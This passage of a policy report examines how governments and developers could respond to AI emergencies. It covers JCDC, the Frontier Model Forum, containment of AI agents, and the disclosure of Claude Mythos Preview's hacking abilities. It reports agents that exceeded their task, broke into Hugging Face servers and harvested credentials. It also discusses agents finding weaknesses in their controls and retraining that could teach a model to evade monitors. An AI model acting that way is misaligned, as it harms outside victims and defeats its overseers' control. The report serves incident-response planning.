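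Most of this praise comes from people with a connection to JCDC. The committee advises CISA's director. Mark Montgomery, who works for FDD, also worked for the congressional commission that had recommended a joint cyber planning office, and he welcomed JCDC's launch in an interview with Inside Cybersecurity. None of these accounts includes an estimate of how much sooner companies repaired Log4j because of JCDC. A 2024 bill in Congress would have required performance measures, a charter and a 25-member advisory council.

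Both episodes also suited voluntary sharing. The Log4j flaw was already public, and members could discuss it without admitting their own mistakes. In the Ukraine episode, members were worried about the same foreign government. A frontier developer whose agents had broken into a hospital might be less willing to share, because the information would be about itself.

### What members complained about

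In February 2024 several unnamed participants complained to Politico that JCDC was mismanaged, was slow to act on tips and had too few technical experts, according to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*. A few anonymous critics cannot represent more than 300 organisations, but some of their complaints resemble an older one, that companies in such partnerships send information to the government and hear little back. Easterly partly conceded this, saying JCDC asked the government to be responsive and transparent and to add value every time it dealt with companies, "which has not always been the case".

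The rules for joining were unclear too. *Building Regional Cyber Coalitions*, from the Federation of American Scientists, called them vague and said they seemed to favour established companies. In June 2024 the advisory committee recommended that CISA set clear criteria within 60 days for joining and for staying a member. CISA's published answer is that it welcomes any critical infrastructure organisation, and any other body with useful expertise or a useful view of threats, provided that it contributes actively. This is too broad for a start-up with a powerful new model to tell whether it would be admitted.

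The committee also wanted JCDC to spend less time on policy and to keep a "smart Rolodex", a directory of members and what each does best. JCDC would test its contacts in an exercise at least every six months. An AI version of the directory could also list the executives who can halt each developer's models.

Legal risk is another reason for companies to hold back. Easterly noted that many were used to dealing with the government through lawyers and lobbyists, and JCDC was asking them to send engineers instead. The 2015 information-sharing law offers them only conditional protection and has lapsed repeatedly. FDD (2026) argued in February that the government could not rebuild companies' trust unless Congress enacted lasting protection.

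### Contractors, staff and partnerships since 2025

JCDC has always had few federal employees, and contractors did much of its daily work, from writing memos to arranging meetings. In July 2025 a contract with the consultancy ICF expired because the Department of Homeland Security did not renew it in time. One person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that JCDC went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10, and a second confirmed that it had lost more than 100. The partnerships team had only a few federal employees to manage relations with more than 100 agencies.

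CISA replied that it was eliminating waste, reviewing its contracts and taking steps to avoid any effect on operations, but declined to identify the steps. A few weeks earlier, its acting director at the time, Bridget Bean, had said the agency had "the right team in place", according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). But Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association through which security companies share data, said that some infrastructure operators had heard nothing from CISA for months and that many of its regional staff had left, according to Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0* (2025).

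In the same period the department closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which since 2006 had let companies and agencies discuss sensitive weaknesses without following the open-meeting rules that normally apply to federal advisory committees. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, came only in mid-2026. It has four types of council and is authorized for an initial two years (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

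JCDC still existed in 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense* reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, named it in May as one of the partnerships through which the agency wanted closer operational work with industry. He was also planning a new working group on homeland defence. It is unclear how many people now work on JCDC, or whether it has replaced the contractors it lost. An AI plan that assigns work to JCDC should first confirm who would answer a message at night.

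### Two exercises on AI

In June 2024, JCDC ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss what they would do at each stage of an invented emergency. More than 50 AI experts took part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia.

The scenario was a multistage cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Statements from the companies indicate that an adversary had compromised the system, so AI was the target. Participants practised sharing information across their organisations and compared their response procedures. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says the organisers also wanted to learn what companies and agencies needed from one another and where their response plans were weak.

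CISA named 13 companies that took part, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chip maker NVIDIA and several firms that sell security for AI. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the list, although other technology firms also attended. The FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department took part, and cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed, according to CyberScoop (2024).

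A second exercise later that year tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. Testing the draft first was sensible because its future users could find faults before CISA published it. CISA has not said publicly how long participants took to reach a decision or where they disagreed, so outsiders cannot judge how well either exercise went. Two years later OpenAI was responding to its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, which was quite unlike the scenario it had rehearsed.

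### What the playbook asks for and what it leaves out

CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, six days before the change of administration. It asks AI developers, providers and users to tell CISA voluntarily about incidents and vulnerabilities that affect AI systems. A report would describe what happened and how the company found it, which models and systems it affected, any technical traces of the attacker, the likely consequences, and how the company had responded. The sender would also mark how widely CISA could share the information.

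This works well for case B, in which intruders steal a dangerous model. The developer could send CISA the intruders' internet addresses and methods, and CISA could help other developers check whether the same group was in their networks.

It works much less well for the other cases. The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as something that, without lawful authority, endangers an AI system or the systems and data that depend on it. This is nearly the same definition as in section 3552 of the law on federal information security. When attackers misuse a commercial model (case A), the model is undamaged. When a developer's agents attack outsiders (case C), the developer's own systems may be working normally. A dangerous test result (case D) has not endangered any system.

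A developer could still report any of these cases through JCDC's channels, and CISA would be very unlikely to refuse the information. But a playbook is most useful to a tired employee who wants to know whether to call and what to say, and this one gives little guidance on cases C and D. An update could add an entry for agents that exceed their instructions. Under that entry, the developer would report the facts included in any first notice, plus the task the agents had been given and the other copies still running.

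### Whether the model suits frontier developers

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so their response teams would fit into one JCDC channel. In a small group, members can more easily know who they are talking to and notice a leak. Deciding who else to admit is harder. Cloud providers can cut off access to computers, and companies like Hugging Face can be both victims and hosts of models that anyone can download. If they all joined permanently, the group would soon be too large for frank discussion. JCDC's practice of opening a temporary channel for each problem is a reasonable way to include them.

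If Hugging Face had used such a channel in July 2026 to post the server address it found during its investigation, OpenAI might have recognised its own machine before 20 July. OpenAI would have needed to monitor the channel, but not to admit anything.

Trust between rivals is harder to arrange. JCDC has persuaded competing cloud and security companies to talk to each other, but mostly about outsiders who threaten them all. AI developers face such threats too. On 8 September 2026 CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of large campaigns to copy the abilities of American models by training their own models on the answers. The agencies urged developers and cloud platforms to share intelligence about the campaigns, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. Each developer sees only the accounts that query its own models, so all of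 them gain by sharing what they find.

A developer that reports its own agents' misconduct gets much less in return. The report may reveal an unreleased model or a weakness in the developer's testing, and a competitor could use either. The FBI and the Justice Department also belong to JCDC, which raises the same difficulty as the developer's seat in a UCG. A containment channel could exclude both rivals and prosecutors at first, and CISA could send other companies a version of the report without the developer's name, which would still warn them how the agents escaped.

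The legal protection is also narrower than developers would need. The 2015 law's antitrust exemption covers the exchange of information about cyber threats. It probably does not cover an agreement among competitors to delay their models, even if they all want to because of a dangerous capability. A joint plan can avoid this problem if officials issue the warning and each developer decides separately how to respond. The plan should also cover information about a model's skill in biology, which is hard to describe as a cyber threat.

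Staffing is the weakest condition. If a developer sends a transcript of an agent's reasoning, someone in the government has to judge within hours whether other systems are at risk. JCDC's members were complaining of a shortage of technical experts even before the cuts, and an expert in network intrusions may not know how to interpret such a transcript. CAISI has people who test models, and placing one of them in a JCDC channel during an emergency would take few resources. Without such a person, companies would take the legal risk of sharing and get little protection in return.

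JCDC's small groups, shared channels and regular rehearsals are therefore a good basis for planning for AI emergencies, but its present staffing and its definition of an incident are not.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers also have a private arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, partly to create secure channels in which member companies could share information. Slides from a May 2026 workshop at NIST list three subjects:

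- Vulnerabilities are flaws that someone could exploit to undermine a model's safety, security or intended working, such as a way around its safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

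The third subject covers case D, which the playbook leaves out. The Forum's members can also discuss models in terms that their competitors' specialists will understand. The Forum does better than JCDC on the number of members and on expertise, and competitors may speak more freely when no prosecutor is present. Case C fits the Forum's categories only loosely, because an agent that breaks out on its own may be displaying a flaw in the model rather than exploiting one.

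But the Forum cannot warn thousands of hospitals or open a criminal investigation. It has no role in mandatory incident reporting, and its slides advise against designing sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a reporting duty. That is fair for routine exchanges, because companies will mention fewer problems if they must file a report each time. In an emergency, it could leave the government unaware of a danger that several developers know about. The slides also warn against treating a reporting mandate as a substitute for the ability to respond, and recommend building on institutions that already respond well.

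The two bodies could work together under one rule. Members would keep their ordinary discussions private, but if one of them described a danger that was already affecting outsiders or might do so within days, the developer concerned would have to tell CISA the same day. The Forum could write this rule into its terms without waiting for a law. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much its members share, and the members' slow disclosures during 2026 are a reason not to assume that the private channel is working.

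### The November 2026 bills

House Republicans introduced two bills on 18 November 2026 that bear on CISA's expertise and its ties with technology companies. Representative Vince Fong's BRIDGE AI Act would create a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from national laboratories, federally funded research centres, universities and private companies, according to ExecutiveGov. This would address JCDC's most serious shortage, but it would create a conflict of interest if a specialist on loan from a developer had to assess that company's incident or read a competitor's confidential report. CISA could keep such specialists off cases that involve their employer or its direct rivals, but there are so few frontier developers that this might exclude them from much of the work they were best qualified to do.

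Representative Andy Ogles's SECURE IT Act would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's existing responsibility for the information technology sector, which the department would carry out through CISA. Infosecurity Magazine describes this as reinforcing the department's role in coordinating with industry. The act would make it harder for a later administration to move the responsibility elsewhere and would give CISA a stronger case for being included when the White House deals with AI companies, but it would not by itself provide staff.

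Neither bill's summary mentions a duty on developers to join JCDC or share information. Both bills had only just been introduced, and a pilot programme takes time to recruit and clear its first specialists. Even without the bills, CISA could update the playbook, open a channel for frontier developers and run a third exercise.

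## Containing AI agents: response teams and the problem of speed

Once officials and a developer are in contact, somebody has to stop the agents and repair the damage. In a cyber incident, a response team does this, made up of the victim's own staff, a hired security firm or specialists from a CERT. These teams follow a well-tested routine, and much of it works for AI. Containment is the hardest step to adapt, because agents can do a lot of damage while people are deciding whether to switch them off.

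### The response cycle

NIST's advice on handling computer incidents goes back to 1991, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). The main guide, SP 800-61, is now in its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose criminals get into a hospital's network and start encrypting its files. The hospital has prepared by keeping backups and deciding who may disconnect a server. Its monitoring software detects the sudden changes and raises an alert. Responders analyse the alert, find that the criminals are using a nurse's stolen password, and search other machines for signs of the same intrusion. They contain the attack by disconnecting the affected servers and disabling the account. Then they remove the malicious software and close the gap that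 let it in. To recover, they check that the backups are clean and restore the most urgent systems first. Afterwards they write a report on what the hospital should change.

A CERT can advise the hospital at each step and compare the attack with reports from other victims.

When NIST published the previous revision in 2012, teams usually finished responding and recovering within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months. They therefore advise teams to share lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for recovery to end.

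### The same steps for a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published joint guidance with ten practices for control incidents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The practices build on SP 800-61 and on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models securely, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

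Before running the agents, the developer prepares by giving each one only the access its task needs, building a quick way to stop it and holding drills. National Law Review reports that the agencies tell developers to expect agents to find weaknesses in their controls, and to start a test only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. For detection, the developer defines what each agent may do and monitors both its actions and its written reasoning. Nelson and colleagues also recommend being ready for a call from an outsider who says that one of the organisation's systems is attacking theirs.

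During the response, the developer preserves the model's weights, the test environment and time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs. Copying logs to separate storage while the agents are running avoids most of the conflict between preserving evidence and shutting down quickly. People verify the key facts, but investigators may also use AI to check the evidence. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack gave much of their analysis to AI agents. Any model used to check evidence should come from a different family than the one under investigation.

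The developer also shuts down the affected agents automatically and pauses similar ones. Pausing similar agents makes sense because many may be copies of one model, as they were in July. The developer then revokes any credentials the agents obtained and rebuilds the systems they entered. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should also cover failures of the monitoring itself, when the developer cannot see what its agents are doing.

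Before restarting, the developer checks that its monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. It also tests whether the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying a record of what the agents did. It then documents the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

### Where the cyber routine falls short

More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's summary of the workshop, Internal Report 8621, warns that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI, according to MeriTalk. NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 but has set no deadline, so anyone drafting a plan now will have to address several gaps without the revised guidance.

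Isolating a computer is often enough to contain ordinary malware. An agent may be working through many online services at once, so participants warned that isolating one machine might not stop it. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted more attention to containment based on an agent's permissions. Responders would find every service the agent could use and cancel its access.

No single organisation can do all of this. The October practices tell developers to revoke credentials "under the organization's control", as TechRadar points out, which leaves victims to cancel their own. In July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of its stolen credentials when OpenAI called about them. Within the first hours of an incident, a developer should therefore send each victim a list of the credentials its agents obtained, even if it cannot yet explain the attack.

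Many organisations could not act on such a list quickly. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) describes accounts and access keys that companies create for AI systems but leave out of the inventories their responders use, so the responders don't know what will stop working if they cancel one. Saul runs the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with security incidents, so he sees many such cases, though he gives no count in his slides.

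AI incidents are also hard to reproduce. The replay test in the October practices partly avoids this problem, since it feeds recorded actions to the monitors and doesn't need the model to repeat them. But passing the test shows only that the controls would catch the same actions, and the next agent may do something else.

The developer usually holds the record of the agent's reasoning, so workshop participants suggested contracts that give customers audit rights and require suppliers to preserve evidence and report incidents. Such contracts would help a company whose own purchasing agent went wrong, but not a hospital attacked by an agent from a developer it had never dealt with. The records may contain confidential information about other people, so a developer needs to decide beforehand what it can release quickly.

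Responders can remove the cause of a ransomware attack by deleting the malicious software. An AI agent that attacks outsiders, however, may be running exactly the software its developer installed, and the behaviour may come from the trained model. If so, restoring the same weights from a clean backup also restores the behaviour, and the developer has to retrain the model, restrict what it can do or stop using it.

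Retraining may teach a model to avoid being caught if the developer penalises it only when a monitor detects misconduct. The October practices therefore call for recovery methods that neither reinforce the misconduct nor make later misconduct harder to detect.

### How fast people and agents act

The table compares times from SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and the July 2026 break-ins with an FBI figure for attacks that used ARTEX, an AI tool that automates break-ins.

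| Who acted | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Colonial employee finds the ransom note | Whole pipeline stops | About 70 minutes |
| People | Monitoring tool alerts OpenAI | Responders begin stopping the agents | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| People | Colonial employee finds the ransom note | CISA joins a call with the company | About 7 hours |
| People | CISA issues its SolarWinds directive | Agencies announce a UCG | 3 days |
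| People | Attack on Hugging Face ends | OpenAI identifies its agents as the source | 7 days |
| People | Altered SolarWinds updates first appear | FireEye makes the attack public | More than 8 months |
| Agents | ARTEX users begin targeting a victim | They gain privileged access | Under 3 hours, in some cases |
| Agents | OpenAI's agents run commands on one Hugging Face server | They gain administrator-level access to several clusters | Under 13 hours |

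The FBI published its figure on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The figure describes only some intrusions, presumably the fastest, so it is a poor guide to the typical attack. It is still a reasonable basis for planning, because a response team has to cope with fast attackers as well as average ones.

If an alert sounded the moment an ARTEX attack began, a team as slow as OpenAI's would start containing it at least two and a half hours after the intruders had gained privileged access, while a team as fast as Colonial's would finish almost two hours before that point. While OpenAI's responders were investigating the alert on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, an average of one every 21 seconds.

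Colonial had some advantages. A ransom note is much easier to interpret than an alert about odd activity in a research system, and the control-room supervisor did not need permission to act. He shut down everything, which is quick but costly.

Two security companies that sell products promising faster defence report more dramatic figures. A manager at Elastic cited company research that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. That measures an early step, not the time it takes to do serious harm. CrowdStrike said a Chinese group had used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, or roughly 13 a day. If that figure is roughly right, the number of victims may strain CISA more than the speed of any single break-in, because the agency cannot send people to 13 new victims every day.

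According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), current attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed, so they are more likely to set off alarms. Once an alarm goes off, the delay comes from people. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, said an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour.

Only containment has to happen at this speed. Recovery can take weeks, and restarting too early may bring the attack back. A plan should therefore make agents easy to stop and deliberately slow to restart.

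### Deciding in advance who can stop what

Nelson and colleagues say an incident policy should state which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down systems. They suggest automating some containment, such as quarantining an infected file or isolating a computer, while an organisation's leaders may keep the decision to shut down critical services.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), offers a sample division of responsibility in which an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and lawyers advise. Consulting lawyers is reasonable before withdrawing a product from customers, but it would waste time before stopping a test that has no customers.

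Developers can settle most of this through their own policies, whatever legal power the government has to order a shutdown. One workable division is:

| Action | Who can take it alone | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one agent in a test | An automatic monitor | Some lost computing time |
| Pause all tests of the same model | The engineer on call | Hours or days of lost research |
| Revoke a credential | The security staff of whoever issued it | Any service that relies on it fails |
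| Withdraw a model from customers | A named executive who is reachable at any hour | Hospitals and businesses lose a tool they use |
| Restart after an incident | Nobody; senior leaders decide after checks | The attack may resume |

Each stop should also have an expiry or review time. If the on-call engineer pauses all tests, for example, a senior manager could review the pause within four hours. Engineers will be more willing to act on a doubtful alert if they know someone will soon check their decision.

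The cloud provider can serve as a backup. Nelson and colleagues suggest authorising internet and cloud providers to contain certain attacks automatically. A developer that rents computers from a cloud provider could arrange for the provider to cut the test systems' outside connections if none of the developer's staff answer an alarm within 15 minutes.

A mistaken automatic shutdown can do a lot of harm. Saul warns that stopping an agent halfway through a task can corrupt data that other systems use, and that going back to an earlier model can break services built on the newer one. He says containment sometimes does more damage than the attacker. The CrowdStrike outage shows how far an error in security software can spread, although it was not caused by a containment measure.

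A simple calculation helps to decide what to automate. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is genuine, *h* the harm per hour of a real attack, *t* the hours a person would take to decide, and *F* the cost of a false shutdown. Stopping automatically is better than waiting if

*p* × *h* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose one alarm in ten is genuine and a real attack does $100,000 of damage an hour. If people take five and a half hours to decide, as at OpenAI, an automatic stop is worthwhile as long as a false stop costs less than about $61,000. Stopping a single test would usually cost less than that, but stopping a model that thousands of businesses use would cost more. If people can decide in one hour, the limit drops to about $11,000. A developer with a good on-call team can therefore leave more decisions to people.

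The dollar figures are invented, and the formula assumes damage builds at a steady rate. Agents that spread may do most of their harm later, which strengthens the case for stopping them early. An attacker might also set off false alarms to shut down a hospital's systems, which is a reason to keep automatic stops small.

Japan's approach to AI incidents focuses on keeping them small. The government's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (AI Safety Institute, 2026) rates a system by how well responders can observe and control it. Responders who can control a system but can't see what is wrong tend to shut down too much, while those who can see the problem but lack the controls can't intervene. The institute recommends designing systems so that responders can disable one tool or switch to another version of the model while everything else keeps running.

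This makes the most sense for companies that use AI in their daily business, the document's main audience. A frontier developer testing an unreleased model has fewer customers to protect and is less certain what the model may do next, so it should be more willing to stop everything.

The institute also imagines an AI "incident judge" that would work out the extent of an incident and contain it without waiting for people. That would solve the problem of speed if the judge were reliable, but the document gives only hypothetical examples. The October practices are more cautious, advising developers to test their monitors against attack and to assume that the material the monitors read may be hostile. An AI judge could reasonably stop a test on its own, but a person should decide whether to restart it.

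### The teams that exist

In November 2023, Carnegie Mellon University, home of the first CERT, announced an AI Security Incident Response Team to extend the CERT's traditional work to AI. Researchers report a flaw in an AI product, and the team analyses it and works with the manufacturer on a repair and a public warning. The team would be useful in case C if the developer's agents had exploited a flaw in widely used software. But it depends on the developer's cooperation, and it may have little to coordinate if the cause is a model's behaviour rather than a flaw that someone can patch.

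Japan's institute has published a method, but publishing a method does not create a standing team that a victim can call. Amazon's team is available around the clock and has engineers who know the company's cloud, but it works for Amazon's customers.

CISA has the most direct experience of AI-driven attacks. In an alert on 30 November 2026, it said it had responded to numerous incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", its term for tools such as ARTEX. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA did not say how many incidents there were, according to MeriTalk, so it is hard to judge how much practice its staff have had.

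The alert says these tools change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' methods or the weaknesses they look for. Its advice is therefore mostly familiar: expose fewer systems to the internet, fix dangerous flaws sooner and restrict what each account can reach. CISA also tells organisations to keep their logs on a separate, protected system and to name the people who may contain an attack. These measures would help a hospital just as much if the agents were acting without a human attacker.

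But the incidents in the alert belong to case A, in which people use AI to attack others. They also offer little practice in stopping an attack at its source. The FBI found that ARTEX works with models from many suppliers and that its users mostly chose Chinese ones, so no American developer could have ended the attacks by closing accounts. The tool's author withdrew the original code on 8 October, but copies continued to spread. In case C, one company may be able to stop all the agents, and responders need to know how to work with that company.

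To contain AI agents, response teams would need people who can read an agent's transcript and judge within an hour which other agents to pause. They would also need quick access to the developer's logs, and engineers who can confirm that a shutdown has reached every copy of the model. CISA's network specialists are unlikely to have all these skills. CAISI's testers have some of them, but CAISI has no known emergency service.

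CISA and CAISI could form a small joint team that is on call at all hours. Each frontier developer would sign the team's confidentiality agreements and access rules in advance. The team's fly-away kit should include a model to analyse attack code, a second model from a different family to check the results, and secure storage for a developer's records.

The same team would be less useful in case D, where a developer finds a dangerous capability before anyone has misused it. The team would have no rogue agents to stop and no damaged systems to restore. The first job would be to check the developer's test result, which requires access to the unreleased model and experts in the relevant danger, including biologists if the model might help someone make a pathogen.

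## Responding to a dangerous capability before any harm

In case D, a developer discovers that its model can do something dangerous, but nobody has attacked anything yet. Cybersecurity specialists face a similar problem when someone finds a flaw in widely used software before criminals do. Their procedure, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, is the closest cyber equivalent to a plan for case D. The comparison became practical in 2026, when first Anthropic and then OpenAI announced models that were exceptionally good at finding and exploiting such flaws.

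### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the software that hospitals use to store X-rays. She privately gives the maker enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem. If the maker doesn't answer, or if several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator can find the right people at each company and agree on a publication date with them. The maker distributes a fix, the hospitals install it, and the researcher then publishes the details so other programmers can avoid the same mistake. CISA acts as a coordinator through an online platform called VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

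By convention, a finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that is sooner, according to Anthropic's May 2026 progress report *Project Glasswing*. A coordinator usually can't force a company to repair its product, but the deadline puts pressure on the company because it knows the flaw will become public anyway.

PPD-41 lets officials treat an exploitable flaw as a cyber incident before any attack, but it gives them no power to make a company write a fix or to act on the AI model that found the flaw.

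### How a capability differs from a flaw

| | Flaw in one program | Model that is good at hacking | Model that is good at designing pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The program's maker and users | Makers and users of all the software the model can break | DNA suppliers, laboratories, health agencies and drug makers |
| Main remedy | One patch | Thousands of patches, and limits on who can use the model | Limits on the model, screening of DNA orders, vaccines and treatments |
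| What sets the deadline | The finder or coordinator | The next developer to build a similar model | The next developer to build a similar model |
| Effect of publishing details | Fairly safe once most users have the patch | Helps attackers until most of the software has been repaired | May help attackers indefinitely |

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, but unlike a patch for a software flaw, these safeguards leave the skill in the model's weights, and some users will find ways around them. Removing the skill may also damage the product. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic did not specifically train its model to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing software.

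Another difference is that a researcher can give a slow company an extra month before disclosing a software flaw, but nobody can extend the deadline when the danger comes from a competitor's next model.

Another difference is that the researcher who finds a flaw usually has no stake in the product, while an AI developer that finds a dangerous capability also wants to sell the model. The developer may play the danger down to get permission for a release, or play it up because a frightening model attracts attention, so someone outside the company needs to check the result.

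### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In the company's tests, engineers put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet and briefly instructed the model to find a security flaw. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

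Mythos found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Carlini and colleagues. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered it and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total. Mythos could also turn flaws into working attacks. It produced 181 in a test on Firefox, where Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an attack in the evening and had one by the next morning.

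Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it for defence. Its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic was discussing the model's abilities with US officials, but it ran the programme itself.

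The idea was to give defenders a head start, and the companies repairing their own products made good use of it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to its public dashboard, as quoted by the security site Openwall (2026). Anthropic's May report gave three reasons: most of the 90-day periods had not ended, some projects had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

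The first explanation is now weaker. About five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, 245 withdrawn reports and two duplicates in Anthropic's public records. Even if all of those entries came from the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, more than 1,100 had no known fix after 90 days. VulnCheck also points out that fewer than 1% of Anthropic's 26,153 claimed findings had been fixed. That comparison is too harsh, because people had not yet checked most of the findings.

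Disclosure deadlines are based on the assumption that a maker could repair the flaw in time if it tried. When the maker is two volunteers with 50 reports waiting, publishing on day 90 gives attackers a list of unrepaired flaws, but delaying publication removes the pressure to repair them. A government that wants to use this procedure for case D should therefore expect to pay for repairs. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, even though it considers the main constraint to be people's time to check and fix flaws.

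In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project a "fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos found flaws better than other models. Anthropic's May report offers some evidence against him. According to the report, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks, though these test attacking networks and not only finding flaws. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic kept the details to itself is harder to answer. The company had a good reason for secrecy, since most of the flaws were unrepaired, but outsiders couldn't judge how urgent the problem was. If Schneier is right about the other models, holding back Mythos also gave defenders less time than it seemed to.

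### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a permanent four-part process for models like Mythos.

| Part | What the order asks for | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | The Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, forms a voluntary body to find and check software flaws and coordinate repairs, within 30 days | The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle |
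| Classified benchmarking | The Treasury, NSA and CISA develop secret tests of models' cyber abilities, within 60 days | The tests and the threshold are not public |
| "Covered frontier models" | The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold | It was unclear in October which models were covered |
| Early access | Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners | Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it |

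The 30 days come before a developer gives the model to trusted partners, which may be well before it goes on sale. Officials would see a model like Mythos before Apple or Microsoft did, so they could help choose which companies received it next. The order also directs CISA to make defensive tools available to organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which were not among the partners Anthropic named in April.

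Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen, and said a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him the only change was a shorter deadline for the clearinghouse, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), citing Politico, supports Warner's account that the earlier draft went further.

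The administration soon went beyond voluntary cooperation. Ten days after the order, it used export controls against two newer Anthropic models, which led to a 19-day shutdown, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next release (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*), and OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Developers could not have predicted either step from the order.

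The secrecy around the framework makes this worse. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it, and it remained unpublished in mid-October. Officials have a reason to keep the tests classified, because the tests may reveal which weaknesses worry them most. De Mooy answers that the government can publish a threshold and keep the tests secret. For decades, export rules set a public threshold for encryption by stating the key lengths that brought a product under control. With a similar rule for AI, a developer would know when to call, although a model's hacking ability is harder to express as a single number.

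Gold Eagle deals with the shortage of people to check and repair flaws. A White House official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would decide which flaws mattered most and fix them. By early November, CISA and the Treasury had launched software that checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes suitable ones to VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov. Removing duplicates should help maintainers who receive the same AI-generated report from several people.

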